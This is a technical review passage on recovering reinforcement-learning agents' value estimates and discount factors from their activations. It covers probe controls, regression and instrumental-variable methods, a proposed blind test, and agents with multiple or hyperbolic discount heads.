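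The method does not apply directly to single-player games, which have no opposing viewpoint. In notes posted by Dumas and colleagues, team member Robert Klassert proposed recording games played by the agent and by noisier versions of it, then training a probe for each version. The loss could require the probes' values to match the returns, to satisfy the Bellman equation, to vary between states, and to be higher for the agent than for the noisier versions. Only the first two conditions need reward data and a γ chosen by the experimenter. A commenter objected that using the true reward was a kind of cheating if the purpose was to learn what the agent itself wanted.

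### What actors and critics encode

An actor may have little need for a value estimate. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The best action depends only on whether the current part is defective, so an ideal actor could ignore how many parts are left. A critic has to account for that number as well, because each remaining part is another chance of reward and so affects the value.

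The critic's ideal representation may not contain enough information to choose actions. A good part and a defective part can have the same value if the agent will handle both correctly, so a critic can represent them identically. An agent given only that representation could not determine which parts to accept.

Garcin and colleagues tested whether real networks specialise like this by training agents on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. They compared agents whose actor and critic shared a representation with agents that had a separate one for each. They measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent, and it can detect relationships that a linear probe would miss. The table gives the changes from separating the two networks in PPO.

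| Information in the representation about | Change in actor | Change in critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two successive states | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states are successive | −96% | +324% |

Most of this fits the assembly-line example. The critic's representation encoded levels and the transitions between states better than before, and the actor's distinguished actions better. The exception is that value information rose nearly as much in the actor as in the critic, even though the separated actor was no longer trained to predict value.

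Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The critic's estimates help determine the actor's updates, so the actor might have learned from them to extract value information. Or the updates might have led the agent into situations where the screen contained more information about value. To distinguish these, the researchers divided the value information in the actor's representation by the value information in its observations. When they separated the networks, this fraction did not change significantly, but the value information in the observations increased. So in PPO, the actor apparently received more value information but was no better at extracting it.

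A probe could be misled in the same way. One actor may get a higher probe score than another only because it visited states whose value is more obvious. The study also measured value by the discounted rewards that agents later received, not by the agents' own estimates. It therefore shows that an actor's activations contain information about future reward, but not that the actor internally predicts that reward.

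Some training algorithms are designed to put value information into the actor. Phasic policy gradient, for example, periodically trains the actor's representation to predict value as well. In Garcin and colleagues' experiments, this increased the actor's value information only when the extra training used large and varied batches of experience. Researchers who want to read value from an actor therefore need to know whether it shared layers with a critic or received extra value training.

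An actor can also prefer quick rewards without any signal that falls with delay. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly reverse-engineers a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. Some of the network's channels represent planned moves. For example, high activity at a square in a "right" channel means the network plans to push a box right from there. The network extends these plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, a few squares at a time. When a path meets an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along the path until the path disappears. The paper compares the channels to a Q function because their activity affects which of several conflicting moves the agent chooses.

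In training, the agent lost 0.1 reward for every step, so a longer path should have had a lower value. The path channels do not appear to encode this penalty or any discounting. The agent prefers short paths because the two ends of a short path usually meet first, and that plan then suppresses the others. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

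The path channels control this agent's moves but contain no value that falls with distance, even though its choice of short routes might suggest that it discounts delayed rewards. The network has a separate value output, which the researchers think may work by counting the active squares in the plan. A discount factor calculated from that output would not describe how the agent chooses its path. The researchers analyzed one network in detail and found the same main mechanisms in four others.

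### Controls for a value probe

In most games, value is closely related to things visible on the screen, such as the distance to a goal or the number of enemies nearby, so a probe may be able to predict value from a network that does not estimate it. In *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) trained image networks on recordings of Atari games without using the rewards. Linear probes on these networks could still predict, with moderate accuracy, whether a frame came with a reward. The researchers liken this task to predicting value with a very small discount factor.

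A value probe therefore needs comparisons. Researchers can train the same probe on the raw input, or on a network that has never received rewards, and see how much worse it does. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) makes a similar comparison for a robot-control network, though its probes predict changes in the scene rather than value. It compares probes on the network's internal activations with probes on its input embeddings, and uses permutation tests to check that the results are better than chance. Researchers can also give the probe arbitrary labels to learn, a standard safeguard called a control task. If the probe learns these almost as well as the real labels, its success reflects its own ability to learn more than what the network represents.

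*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) combines many such controls in tasks simple enough that the correct answers are known exactly. The agent sees a sequence of symbols, choosing some of them while the rest are drawn at random. Each symbol updates a hidden state according to fixed rules, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if the final state is an accepted one. In the simplest task, the hidden state is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, and the agent has to finish with an even number.

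Allchin's probes look for this hidden state rather than for value, and the two can be very different. In the odd-even task, the agent has a one-half probability of controlling each symbol. With one symbol left, it can guarantee success if it controls the symbol and has an even chance if it does not, so the best achievable value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. This value is the same whether the count is odd or even, and when more symbols are left. A perfect value estimate would therefore stay at 0.75 until the last symbol and contain no information about the hidden state, but the agent needs that state to choose its last symbol correctly. The experiments are therefore useful here for their method, not as evidence about value estimates.

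Allchin scores a probe by how much it improves on always guessing the most common state. If that state occurs 60 per cent of the time and the probe is right 80 per cent of the time, the probe has achieved half of the possible improvement. For a continuous quantity such as value, the corresponding baseline would be to always predict the average. The training and test data come from different episodes. Neighbouring frames are often nearly identical, so a random split would put near-copies of the training data into the test set.

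In games with many levels, testing a value probe on separate episodes may not be enough. Value often depends on the level, since some levels are longer or harder than others, so a probe could learn to identify the level and output its typical value. Testing the probe on levels that were not in its training data would expose this. Some levels should also be new to the agent, as the 100-level CoinRun agent shows, so that the agent's own estimates are tested too.

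Researchers should also test the probe in situations where the usual visible signs of value no longer predict it. One reader of the Pong study suggested moving the bat so that it missed the ball by increasing amounts. The ball's side and direction would stay the same, so they could not explain any change in the probe's output. In CoinRun, the equivalent test would move the coin away from the wall.

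Agents tend to visit a limited range of states, which can make a probe look better than it is. Allchin therefore also tested the probes on sequences of random play. Across 153 randomly generated tasks, 106 networks fell below the pass mark of half the possible improvement on data from the agent's own play, and 112 did so on random play. Ten of those 112 had passed on the agent's own data. Each task's score is an average over five training runs. For a value probe, researchers could use random play to reach unusual states, but they would then have to let the agent take over. A state's value depends on what the agent does next, so if random play continued, the returns would describe the random policy.

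A failed probe also needs a control, since the network might be too small or otherwise unsuitable to hold the information. Allchin trained networks of the same design to predict the hidden state directly, and they succeeded almost perfectly. The reinforcement-learning agents that failed therefore had networks capable of representing the state but did not learn to do so. Failures were most common in tasks where no symbol ever merges two states, so the agent has to track the whole history. In those tasks, 86 of 103 failed, compared with 20 of 50 in the others. If a value probe fails on an actor, training a copy of the actor's network to predict value could serve as the same kind of control.

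Even a probe that passes all these tests shows only that the information is present. To see whether agents used the hidden state, Allchin changed their activations along the direction the probe had found and checked whether they switched to the action the new state called for. As a control, he made equally large changes in random directions. In one task, where the probe could decode the state but the agents performed poorly, they switched as predicted in 4 to 47 per cent of cases across five training runs, compared with 4 to 7 per cent for random directions. In two of the five runs, changes along the probe's direction worked no better than random ones. In seven agents that had been trained further to represent the state, the figures were 32 to 68 per cent, compared with 0 to 21 per cent for random directions.

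An intervention can also fail because the probe has found the wrong direction. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the agent's next move in 53 per cent of cases by editing the channels for its planned movements, but in only 21 per cent by using an earlier probe for the same movements. The probe had also given weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan. For box movements, the two success rates were much closer, at 86 and 83 per cent.

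To test whether an agent relies on its value estimates by changing them, researchers would have to raise the estimate for one action, or for a state that only one action leads to, and check whether the agent chose that action more often. Raising the estimate for the current state does not favour one action over another, so even an agent that relied on its value estimates might behave exactly as before.

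Recent tests of value probes on actors have mostly involved language models. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) used a probe to predict expected reward from an actor's hidden states and compared it with a separately trained critic of similar size to the actor. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) tested whether probes could rank actions by value in agents that navigated a grid or shopped on a simulated website. Ranking actions avoids assuming that the agent and the experimenter measure value on the same scale. The probes detected value information, but the ranking did not determine which action the agents took.

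## Calculating a discount factor from decoded values

Suppose a value probe has passed its controls, and researchers have its output for every step an agent took. When a step brings no reward and can lead to only one next state, the Bellman equation reduces to V(s) = γV(s′), so dividing V(s) by V(s′) gives γ. A real probe has an unknown scale and some error in every reading, so researchers need a regression instead. There seems to be no published method for doing this with decoded values. Except for results credited to a named work, the formulas below are derived from the Bellman equation and basic regression theory, and the numerical examples are invented.

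### Unknown scale and offset

A probe's output v may track the agent's value estimate V in different units, or with a constant added, so that v = aV + b with a and b unknown. Let rₜ be the reward on the step from time t to time t + 1. The Bellman equation is then Vₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁. Multiplying both sides by a and adding b gives

vₜ = a rₜ + γaVₜ₊₁ + b

Since aVₜ₊₁ is the same as vₜ₊₁ − b, this becomes

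vₜ = a rₜ + γvₜ₊₁ + b(1 − γ)

Researchers can therefore regress vₜ on vₜ₊₁ and rₜ, with an intercept. The coefficient of vₜ₊₁ is γ, whatever the scale and offset. The coefficient of rₜ is a, and the intercept then gives b.

For example, suppose an agent walks down a corridor towards a reward of 1, and its last six values are 0.59, 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.90 and 1.0. Each is about 0.9 times the next, so γ is 0.9. A probe that outputs 2V + 3 would give 4.18, 4.31, 4.46, 4.62, 4.80 and 5.00. Dividing neighbouring outputs now gives between 0.96 and 0.97, which would triple the apparent horizon. The regression still works, because each output is 0.9 times the next plus 0.3. (It is sensitive to small errors, though. Rounding the original six values to two decimal places is enough to move the slope from 0.900 to 0.905.)

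A fixed penalty per step, like the 0.1 that the Sokoban agent lost, changes the intercept but not the slope. Rewards for progress do change the slope. If researchers overlooked these rewards, they would get a slope of 0.9 for the corridor agent described earlier, even though its γ was 0.5.

Researchers who want to avoid rewards altogether should use only steps on which no reward was possible. Excluding only the steps on which a reward arrived can bias the estimate. Suppose an agent waits at a machine that, on each step, has a 10 per cent chance of giving a reward of 1 and ending the episode. With a γ of 0.99, waiting is worth 0.917 however long the agent has already waited. Researchers who kept only the steps without a reward would see a constant value and wrongly conclude that γ was 1.

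The derivation also assumes that v is a straight-line function of V. If the probe's output were the square of V, the corridor values would shrink by a factor of 0.81 per step instead of 0.9. A plot of vₜ against vₜ₊₁ would not reveal this error, because the points would still lie on a straight line.

A comparison of three states can reveal whether a probe's output is a nonlinear function of value. None of the states gives an immediate reward. One leads to a good outcome, one to a bad outcome, and one to either with equal probability. Because value is an average, the decoded value of the uncertain state should lie halfway between the other two at any γ. If the probe outputs the square of V and the bad outcome is worth 0, the decoded value of the uncertain state will be only a quarter of that of the good state.

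### Errors in the decoded values

A regression slope is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the right-hand variable, here vₜ₊₁. If the probe's errors at successive steps are independent of each other and of the true values, they increase the variance without changing the covariance. The slope therefore shrinks from γ to γ times the probe's reliability, which is the share of the variance in its output that comes from the value signal.

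With a reliability of 95 per cent, which would be excellent for most probes, a true γ of 0.99 would be estimated as 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. The effective horizon would then appear to be 17 steps instead of 100. More data would reduce the standard error, to about 0.003 with 10,000 independent steps, but the estimate would stay near 0.94.

| Reliability of the probe | Apparent horizon if the true horizon is 10 steps | If it is 100 steps | If it is 1,000 steps |
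|---|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 7 | 17 | 20 |
| 99 per cent | 9 | 50 | 91 |
| 99.9 per cent | 10 | 91 | 500 |

The apparent horizon cannot exceed 1/(1 − reliability), which is 20 steps for a probe that is 95 per cent reliable. With such a probe, agents that plan 100 and 1,000 steps ahead would look almost the same, and both would look short-sighted. This bias is especially a problem when the method is used to check that an agent has a short horizon, because a poor probe can make a long-horizon agent appear to pass.

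Errors in the agent's own estimates can matter as much as errors in the probe. In one step, the CoinRun critic's error about a coin raised its value estimate as much as discounting alone would have in 31 steps.

Researchers can get an upper limit by regressing vₜ₊₁ on vₜ instead and taking the reciprocal of the slope. Errors in vₜ now shrink the slope, so its reciprocal is too large, at γ divided by the reliability. These limits go back to Frisch in 1934. The statistics textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) includes an exercise to prove that the true slope lies between the two estimates if the errors in the two variables are independent of each other and of everything else. The result still holds if the regression includes other variables measured without error, as the reward might be.

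For an agent with a γ of 0.9 and a probe that is 95 per cent reliable, the two estimates are 0.855 and 0.947, so the horizon is somewhere between 7 and 19 steps. For a γ of 0.99, they are 0.94 and 1.04, and the upper estimate is useless because γ can't exceed 1. The upper estimate is below 1 only when the reliability is greater than γ, so the two regressions are least informative about agents with a γ close to 1.

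Without further information, the data may not favour any particular value between the limits. Leonard (2012), in *Estimating a bivariate linear relationship*, notes that the slope is unidentified when the true values and the errors are both normally distributed. With his Bayesian method, values across the whole interval between the two regressions are plausible, and plausibility falls quickly outside it.

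In principle, researchers could recover γ by dividing the slope by a separate estimate of the reliability. They could get that estimate from two probes with independent errors and equal reliability, because the correlation between the probes would equal their reliability. But for patient agents, the result is sensitive to small errors in the estimate. If the true reliability were 95 per cent, an estimate of 96 per cent would give a γ of 0.98 and a horizon of 49 steps, while an estimate of 94 per cent would give a γ slightly above 1.

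All of this assumes that the probe makes fresh errors at every step, which seems unlikely in a game where one frame looks much like the next. If each error instead stayed the same from one step to the next, the errors would add as much to the covariance as to the variance and pull the slope towards 1. With the same 95 per cent reliability and a γ of 0.99, the slope would be 0.9905, which is much closer to the truth than 0.94. However, the reverse regression would also give about 0.9905, so the two limits would nearly coincide, with the true value just outside them. A narrow gap between the two regressions is therefore not evidence that the estimate is right.

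### Comparing states further apart

If no reward is possible for k steps, then Vₜ = γᵏVₜ₊ₖ. Regressing the decoded value vₜ on the later decoded value vₜ₊ₖ gives a slope of γᵏ times the probe's reliability, and the k-th root of that slope is an estimate of γ. The probe's errors shrink the slope only once, however large k is, so they bias the estimate less when k is larger.

With 95 per cent reliability, a γ of 0.99 and a gap of 50 steps, the slope is 0.99⁵⁰ × 0.95, or 0.575. Its fiftieth root is 0.989, which corresponds to a horizon of 91 steps. A gap of 10 steps gives 0.985 and a horizon of 66. Wide gaps also help because errors shared by neighbouring frames have time to disappear.

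Using two gaps can remove the bias entirely. Researchers look back 1 step and 51 steps from the same set of later states. The reliability of the later readings is then the same in both regressions, so it cancels when they divide one slope by the other. The slopes are 0.9405 and 0.569, and dividing the second by the first gives 0.605, which is 0.99⁵⁰. With several gaps, researchers can plot the logarithm of the slope against the gap. The points should lie on a straight line that changes by log γ with each extra step, and a curve would suggest that no single discount factor fits.

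The gap should not be much longer than the horizon. At a γ of 0.9, discounting over 50 steps leaves only half a per cent of a value, too little to distinguish from error. Long stretches without reward are also rare in some games. If rewards arrive during the gap, each one must be discounted by the unknown γ, so researchers have to try many values of γ instead of running a single regression.

### Chance in the environment

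A perfect probe would still give a biased slope if the environment were random. The Bellman equation relates a state's value to the average value of the states that might follow, but researchers see only the state that did follow. The difference between that state's value and the average acts like an error in vₜ₊₁.

Reinforcement-learning researchers face the same problem when they learn values from samples. They want to minimise the squared Bellman error, but according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the average squared TD error also includes γ² times the variance of the next state's value. The lecture note treats γ as fixed and the values as unknown. When the values are known and γ is unknown, the extra term favours low discount factors because it shrinks as γ falls.

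Suppose a state with no immediate reward leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0.6. With a γ of 0.99, its value is 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792. The average squared TD error is 0.0392 at the true γ, but it falls to its minimum of 0.0369 at a γ of 0.932. Researchers who recorded perfect values and chose the γ that minimized this error would therefore get 0.932, a horizon of about 15 steps.

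Comparing states further apart may not correct this, because randomness accumulates with each step. If the predictable share of the variance in value shrinks by 1 per cent with every step, the regression gives a discount factor of 0.98 whether the states are 1 step apart or 50.

The reverse regression does correct it if the probe is accurate. Given the current state, the next value equals Vₜ/γ plus a surprise that averages zero. The surprise is uncorrelated with Vₜ, so regressing Vₜ₊₁ on Vₜ gives a slope of exactly 1/γ.

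Instrumental variables are a standard method for handling both an inaccurate probe and a random environment. An instrumental variable is a measurement that is correlated with the true quantity but not with the errors in measuring it. *Predictive State Temporal Difference Learning* (2010) describes learning values from samples as an errors-in-variables problem and uses an instrumental variable to solve it. *Properties of the Least Squares Temporal Difference learning algorithm* (2013) also uses one to derive a common learning algorithm, because ordinary least squares requires noise that is uncorrelated with its inputs, and the Bellman equation does not guarantee that.

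To estimate γ, the instrument z could be the decoded value from 10 steps earlier. On steps where no reward is possible,

γ = Cov(vₜ, z) / Cov(vₜ₊₁, z)

A surprise after time t can't be correlated with a reading from before t, so it doesn't bias the estimate. The probe's errors don't bias it either, provided that an error made 10 steps ago is unrelated to the current one. If errors stay correlated for longer than that, researchers can use an older reading, though a very old one will have little correlation with the current value and will make the estimate imprecise. Distance to the goal is another possible instrument in games where researchers can measure it directly.

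For a trained agent in a random game, this estimate seems the best starting point. Its weakness is its assumption about how long errors last, which researchers can test by checking whether the estimate stays the same when they use data from further back in time.

### Probes that return the experimenter's discount factor

The regression recovers the discount factor implied by the decoded values, but the researchers may have introduced that factor themselves when they trained the value probe. The probe's training labels are usually the discounted returns that followed each state, and the researchers have to choose a γ to calculate those returns.

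In the earlier example of the 50-step corridor, an agent's value signal falls by 3 per cent per step, so its encoded discount factor is 0.97. The researchers do not know this and compute their labels with 0.99. A probe that can use only the value signal can at best rescale and shift it. Apart from the offset, the probe's output is still multiplied by 0.97 at each step, so the regression correctly returns 0.97.

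However, most networks also represent the agent's position, and a probe with access to position can calculate the distance to the reward and reproduce the labels exactly. The regression then returns 0.99, the discount factor the researchers chose. With equal numbers of readings at every distance, a probe limited to the value signal explains 98 per cent of the variance in the labels, so fitting the remaining 2 per cent is enough to change the estimate from the agent's discount factor to the researchers'.

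Training a probe by TD learning has the same effect. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe to predict from a language model's activations whether its answer to a problem would be correct. They minimised the probe's squared TD errors with a γ of 1 − 10⁻⁵ per token. Over a 16,000-token response, the longest they allowed, this γ discounts a reward at the end to 85 per cent of its full value at the start.

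That choice was reasonable for locating information about success and failure. But the training pushes successive outputs to satisfy the same relation that the regression is meant to detect. Anyone who ran the regression on this probe's output would probably find a γ close to 0.99999 and could easily attribute a horizon of 100,000 tokens to the language model.

Xu and colleagues trained another probe to predict TD errors, with labels that also contained γ. They divided each response into paragraphs and estimated the chance of success at each paragraph break by letting the model finish the response several times. Each label was γ times the new estimate minus the previous one. Lowering γ to 0.99 per paragraph would change any label by less than 0.01, which is small compared with the labels they kept, all larger than 0.3 in absolute value. Labels computed with different values of γ close to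 1 would therefore be nearly the same, so the probe's success is not evidence for any one of those values over another.

Labels taken from a critic depend on the critic's discount factor. *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, the Pong study by Dumas and colleagues, used such labels to train its supervised probes, so a γ calculated from those probes might reflect the critic more than the actor.

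### Signals without a chosen discount factor

When a critic is available, researchers can use its output directly, without a probe or labels. They usually know the discount factor used in training, so the critic is a good place to test the regression before using it elsewhere. The resulting estimate applies only to the critic.

An unsupervised method doesn't use a chosen γ either, but it may find something other than value, such as which side of the court the ball is on in Pong. Almost any quantity that changes slowly has a slope just below 1. If the ball changed sides at random with a 2 per cent chance per frame, a regression on that feature would give a slope of 0.96, which would look like a plausible discount factor with a horizon of 25 frames.

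The reward coefficient helps somewhat in distinguishing a value signal from a feature that merely changes slowly. A value signal should drop when the agent collects a reward, and drop twice as far for a reward twice as large, but there is no reason to expect this of a slowly changing feature.

Labelling each state with the undiscounted eventual outcome, such as a win or a loss, is the same as choosing a γ of 1, so it doesn't avoid the problem. A better option is to train the probe only on states at one fixed distance from a reward, say 10 steps, and label each state with the size of the reward. Discounting multiplies all these values by γ¹⁰, which the probe's unknown scale absorbs, so the same labels work for any γ. Researchers can then apply the probe at other distances and measure how its output falls as the reward gets further away.

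This calculation depends on the network combining a reward's size and delay into one signal. If the network represents them separately, the probe may pick up only the size and show no discounting at any distance, even in an impatient agent. The probe would also need to work at distances outside its training data.

The remaining approach is to train many probes, each on returns computed with a different discount factor, perhaps from 0.9 to 0.999, and compare how well they predict those returns in new episodes. If the network computes one value estimate, the probe trained with the network's own discount factor should do best. The comparison should use the share of variance explained, because both returns and prediction errors are larger at high discount factors.

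The resulting curve is likely to be flat. Even if the only relevant signal in the activations had a discount factor of 0.97, a probe for 0.99 would score 98 per cent on the corridor, while a probe for 0.97 would score 100 per cent. Real returns also depend on chance, and if that limited the best possible score to 60 per cent, the gap would be about one percentage point. If the network also represented the agent's position, probes could predict returns equally well at every discount factor.

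Longer episodes would make the two discount factors easier to distinguish, because the values they produce differ more over greater distances. On a corridor of 300 steps, the probe for 0.99 would score just 81 per cent if the activations contained only the 0.97 signal.

A peak could also be misleading. Returns with a high discount factor depend more on distant rewards, which are harder for any network to predict, so the score may decline as γ rises regardless of what the agent encodes. Researchers should therefore train the same probes on the raw input and measure how much better the probes on activations predict the return at each γ. A peak in that difference would be better evidence about the agent, but not conclusive, because a network might be better at extracting the information needed for some returns for reasons unrelated to its value estimate.

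### A blind test

The best test of whether any of these methods works would be for one team to train agents with secret discount factors and another team to try to recover them from the activations. The agents should behave alike in everything the second team sees, so that the team can't infer the discount factors from behavior.

The fork from earlier would work here, with its delayed reward on the left and a smaller, immediate one on the right. The screen shows the size of the right-hand reward, and the trainers vary it so that the agents learn to consider it. But the second team can run the agents only with a right-hand reward of 0.01. Every agent in the table then turns left, which shows only that its γ is above 0.912.

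| Secret discount factor | Worth of the left arm at the fork | Choice when the right arm pays 0.01 | When it pays 0.15 | When it pays 0.4 | When it pays 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.077 | Left | Right | Right | Right |
| 0.97 | 0.218 | Left | Left | Right | Right |
| 0.99 | 0.605 | Left | Left | Left | Right |
| 0.999 | 0.951 | Left | Left | Left | Left |

The last three columns are based on the assumption that the agents choose according to their training discount factors. The trainers would withhold those forks until the second team had submitted its estimates, and both teams could then check whether the estimates predicted the agents' choices at them. An estimate might match the critic's discount factor and still fail to predict the actor's choices.

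The trainers would also need to remove other clues to the discount factors. They should multiply all rewards by a secret constant, because if the second team knew that the final reward was 1, it could calculate γ from a single accurate reading of 0.605 at the fork. Agents that always turn left may still differ in how often they hesitate or press a useless button, and an entropy-regularised agent's action probabilities depend directly on its Q-values, as Cao and colleagues' formula shows. A third team should therefore try to guess the discount factors from recordings of behaviour alone. If it succeeds, the agents' behaviour is not similar enough.

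The teams should score the estimates by horizon, not by discount factor. Underestimating γ by 0.01 halves the estimated horizon when γ is 0.99, but shortens it by only 9 per cent when γ is 0.90. They should also compare the estimates with a constant guess of 0.99, a common setting that would look fairly accurate if most of the secret discount factors were near it.

The discount factor set in the code may not be the right answer, because training may produce values that don't match it. Besides the risk of early termination, a penalty on large values can lower the encoded discount factor, as Amit and colleagues proved. The size of this effect may differ between states. Suppose every entry in a table of values carries the same penalty, which lowers the encoded discount factor from 0.99 to 0.98 in a state the agent often visits. In a state it visits a tenth as often, the data have a tenth of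 the influence, and the encoded discount factor falls to 0.90. The trainers could avoid this by using no penalties at first and adding them once the second team can recover γ in simpler agents.

The test could start with agents that still have their critics, since the regression should succeed on them. A failure there would suggest a mistake in the method or a critic that does not satisfy the Bellman equation. The trainers could then provide only the actors, starting with those that shared layers with a critic, followed by those that never did.

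A short search of the literature found no published attempt to run such a test or to recover an unknown discount factor from a network's activations, which is weak evidence that none exists. The closest result was Amit and colleagues' proof, which relates training settings to the values an agent learns but does not involve reading those values from activations. The experiment would take little compute in environments as small as a corridor and a fork, where researchers can calculate the correct values exactly.

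## Agents that hold many values at once

A single value estimate adds up all future rewards, so it can't show when they will arrive. At a discount factor γ of 0.99, a value of 8.18 could come from a reward of 8.18 due immediately, 10 in 20 steps or 20 in 89 steps. Some agents keep more detail by learning a separate value for each of several discount factors, predicting the reward at each future step, or estimating the whole distribution of possible returns.

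An observer who can read several of an agent's values can sometimes calculate a discount factor that a single value would leave uncertain. But an agent with values at several discount factors needs a rule for choosing one action from them, and its patience depends on that rule.

### A bank of discount factors

Most agents of this kind have one network with several outputs, called heads. Every head learns from the same experience, but each head k has its own discount factor γₖ, value Vₖ and TD error.

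Suppose an agent has heads for 0.9 and 0.99, and the only reward ahead is 10 points in 20 steps. The two values are 10 × 0.9²⁰ = 1.22 and 10 × 0.99²⁰ = 8.18. Dividing one by the other removes the size of the reward and leaves the delay t:

8.18 / 1.22 = (0.99 / 0.9)ᵗ = 1.1ᵗ

The ratio is about 6.7, and log 6.7 / log 1.1 is about 20. Dividing 8.18 by 0.99²⁰ then gives the reward of 10.

A constant risk of the episode ending doesn't affect the calculated delay, because it shrinks both values by the same factor. With a risk of 1 per cent per step, the calculated delay would still be 20 steps. The calculated reward would be 8.18, which is the reward of 10 multiplied by the chance of surviving to collect it.

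An unknown scale also cancels if both heads share it, but researchers who decode each value with a separate probe can't assume the scales match. If the scale of one probe is 10 per cent too large, the calculated delay is wrong by one step. Researchers also need to know both discount factors, which they could perhaps estimate by running the earlier regression on each head.

The calculation gives the wrong answer if there is more than one reward ahead. Suppose the agent will get 10 points in 5 steps and another 10 in 50 steps. The values at discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99 are then 5.96 and 15.56, the same as for a single reward of 17.2 in about 10 steps. A third head with a discount factor of 0.95 would reveal the mistake, because its value would be 8.5, while the single reward would be worth 10.3.

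### Why the full schedule is hard to recover

With enough heads, it might seem possible to work out every future reward. If rₜ is the average reward at delay t, the value at discount factor γ is

V(γ) = r₀ + r₁γ + r₂γ² + …

Writing γ as e^(−λ) turns each term into rₜe^(−λt). The sum is the Laplace transform of the reward schedule, which converts a function of time into a function of the rate λ. Different schedules have different transforms, so exact values at every discount factor would determine the schedule. If rewards can arrive at only 50 delays, exact values at 50 different discount factors are enough, because they give 50 equations in 50 unknowns.

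A real agent's values contain errors, and very different reward schedules can produce nearly the same values. For example, a reward of 10 at a delay of 20 and two rewards of 5 at delays of 19 and 21 differ in value by 5γ¹⁹(1 − γ)², which is at most 0.007 for any discount factor γ between 0 and 1. An observer would need extremely accurate readings to tell these schedules apart.

Solving the equations magnifies small errors. Suppose an observer knows that rewards can arrive only at delays of 10, 20 and 30, and reads values from heads with discount factors of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. The only actual reward is 10, at a delay of 20. If the 0.95 head's value is read as 3.68 instead of 3.58, and the other two readings are exact, the solution is a reward of −0.7 at a delay of 10, 12.7 at 20 and −2.2 at 30. If the possible delays were 18, 20 and 22, the same error would raise the estimate of the middle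 reward from 10 to about 73.

An observer can reduce these errors by assuming that no reward is negative or that the schedule is smooth, but the answer then depends partly on the assumption. A bank of values is better suited to rough questions, such as whether most of the reward is 10 or 100 steps away.

### Hyperbolic discounting from ordinary values

Designers can also combine the heads into a single value that discounts in a new way. Hyperbolic discounting is hard to learn by TD learning directly because the factor from one step to the next keeps changing. However, an average over many ordinary discount factors produces its weight of 1/(1 + kt) exactly:

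∫₀¹ γᵏᵗ dγ = [γᵏᵗ⁺¹ / (kt + 1)]₀¹ = 1/(1 + kt)

When k is 1, this is the plain average of γᵗ over all discount factors from 0 to 1, and it equals 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 at delays of 1, 2 and 3. The average falls by half over the first step but only by an eleventh over the tenth, because γᵗ quickly shrinks to almost nothing for low discount factors, and the average then depends mostly on the high ones, for which γᵗ shrinks slowly. For other values of k, each head uses γᵏ in place of γ. A value is a sum of discounted rewards, so averaging the heads' values in the same way gives a hyperbolically discounted value.

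Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, simulated an animal as many "micro-agents". Each had its own table of values and its own discount factor, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The micro-agents voted with equal weight on each action.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish used a test designed for animals to measure how the whole agent discounted future rewards. The agent chose between two levers, which gave rewards of different sizes after different delays. The researchers adjusted one delay until the agent chose both levers equally often, then repeated this for different values of the other delay. If the small reward is delayed by one more step, an agent with a single discount factor will still choose both levers equally often when the large reward is also delayed by one more step. For a hyperbolic agent, the large reward must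 be delayed by two more steps if it is twice the size of the small one. The simulated agent followed the hyperbolic pattern.

The micro-agents had to keep their values separate to discount hyperbolically over a series of states. Kurth-Nelson and Redish split a ten-step delay into a chain of ten one-step states and found that an agent applying the hyperbolic formula afresh at each state discounted exponentially. With k at 1, it halved the value ten times, so a reward kept 1/1,024 of its value instead of 1/11. Micro-agents that shared one table of values had the same problem, but micro-agents with their own tables discounted hyperbolically across the chain.

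Researchers who find hyperbolic behaviour in a trained network might look for several value signals with different discount factors. If they could decode only the average of these signals, the discount factor they calculated from it would change with distance from the reward. With a hyperbolic discount rate k of 1, it would be 0.91 ten steps away and 0.5 one step away.

Fedus and colleagues brought the idea to deep reinforcement learning. They first tested it in Pathworld, where an agent chooses one path from several. Path i takes i² steps and ends in a reward of i, and in each test episode the agent faces an unknown risk of dying at every step. The researchers drew this risk from a distribution for which hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.05 is correct. The combined heads predicted the average worth of the paths with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for any single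 discount factor they tried.

An agent with a single γ of 0.975 still picked the best path, but it would value a 100-step path with a reward of 10 at 0.80, when the correct figure is 1.67. A behavioural discount factor that fits one choice perfectly can therefore be badly wrong about another. The hyperbolic agent's advantage also depended on its assumptions about risk. When the researchers drew the risk from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, only slightly lower than the 0.266 for a γ of 0.975.

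Hyper-Rainbow and Multi-Rainbow are Atari agents that add value heads to Rainbow, which combines several improvements to deep Q-learning. Each head is a single layer on top of a shared network. Hyper-Rainbow acted on the hyperbolic combination of heads and beat ordinary Rainbow in 14 of 19 games. Multi-Rainbow learned the same heads but acted on only one of them, and it did not perform significantly differently from Hyper-Rainbow. The improvement apparently came from training the shared network to predict many values, and hyperbolic choice contributed little. The effect also varied by game. In tests on the full set of games, Multi-Rainbow raised the average score in Seaquest from 11,792 to 64,985 but lowered it in Private Eye from 21,591 to 889.

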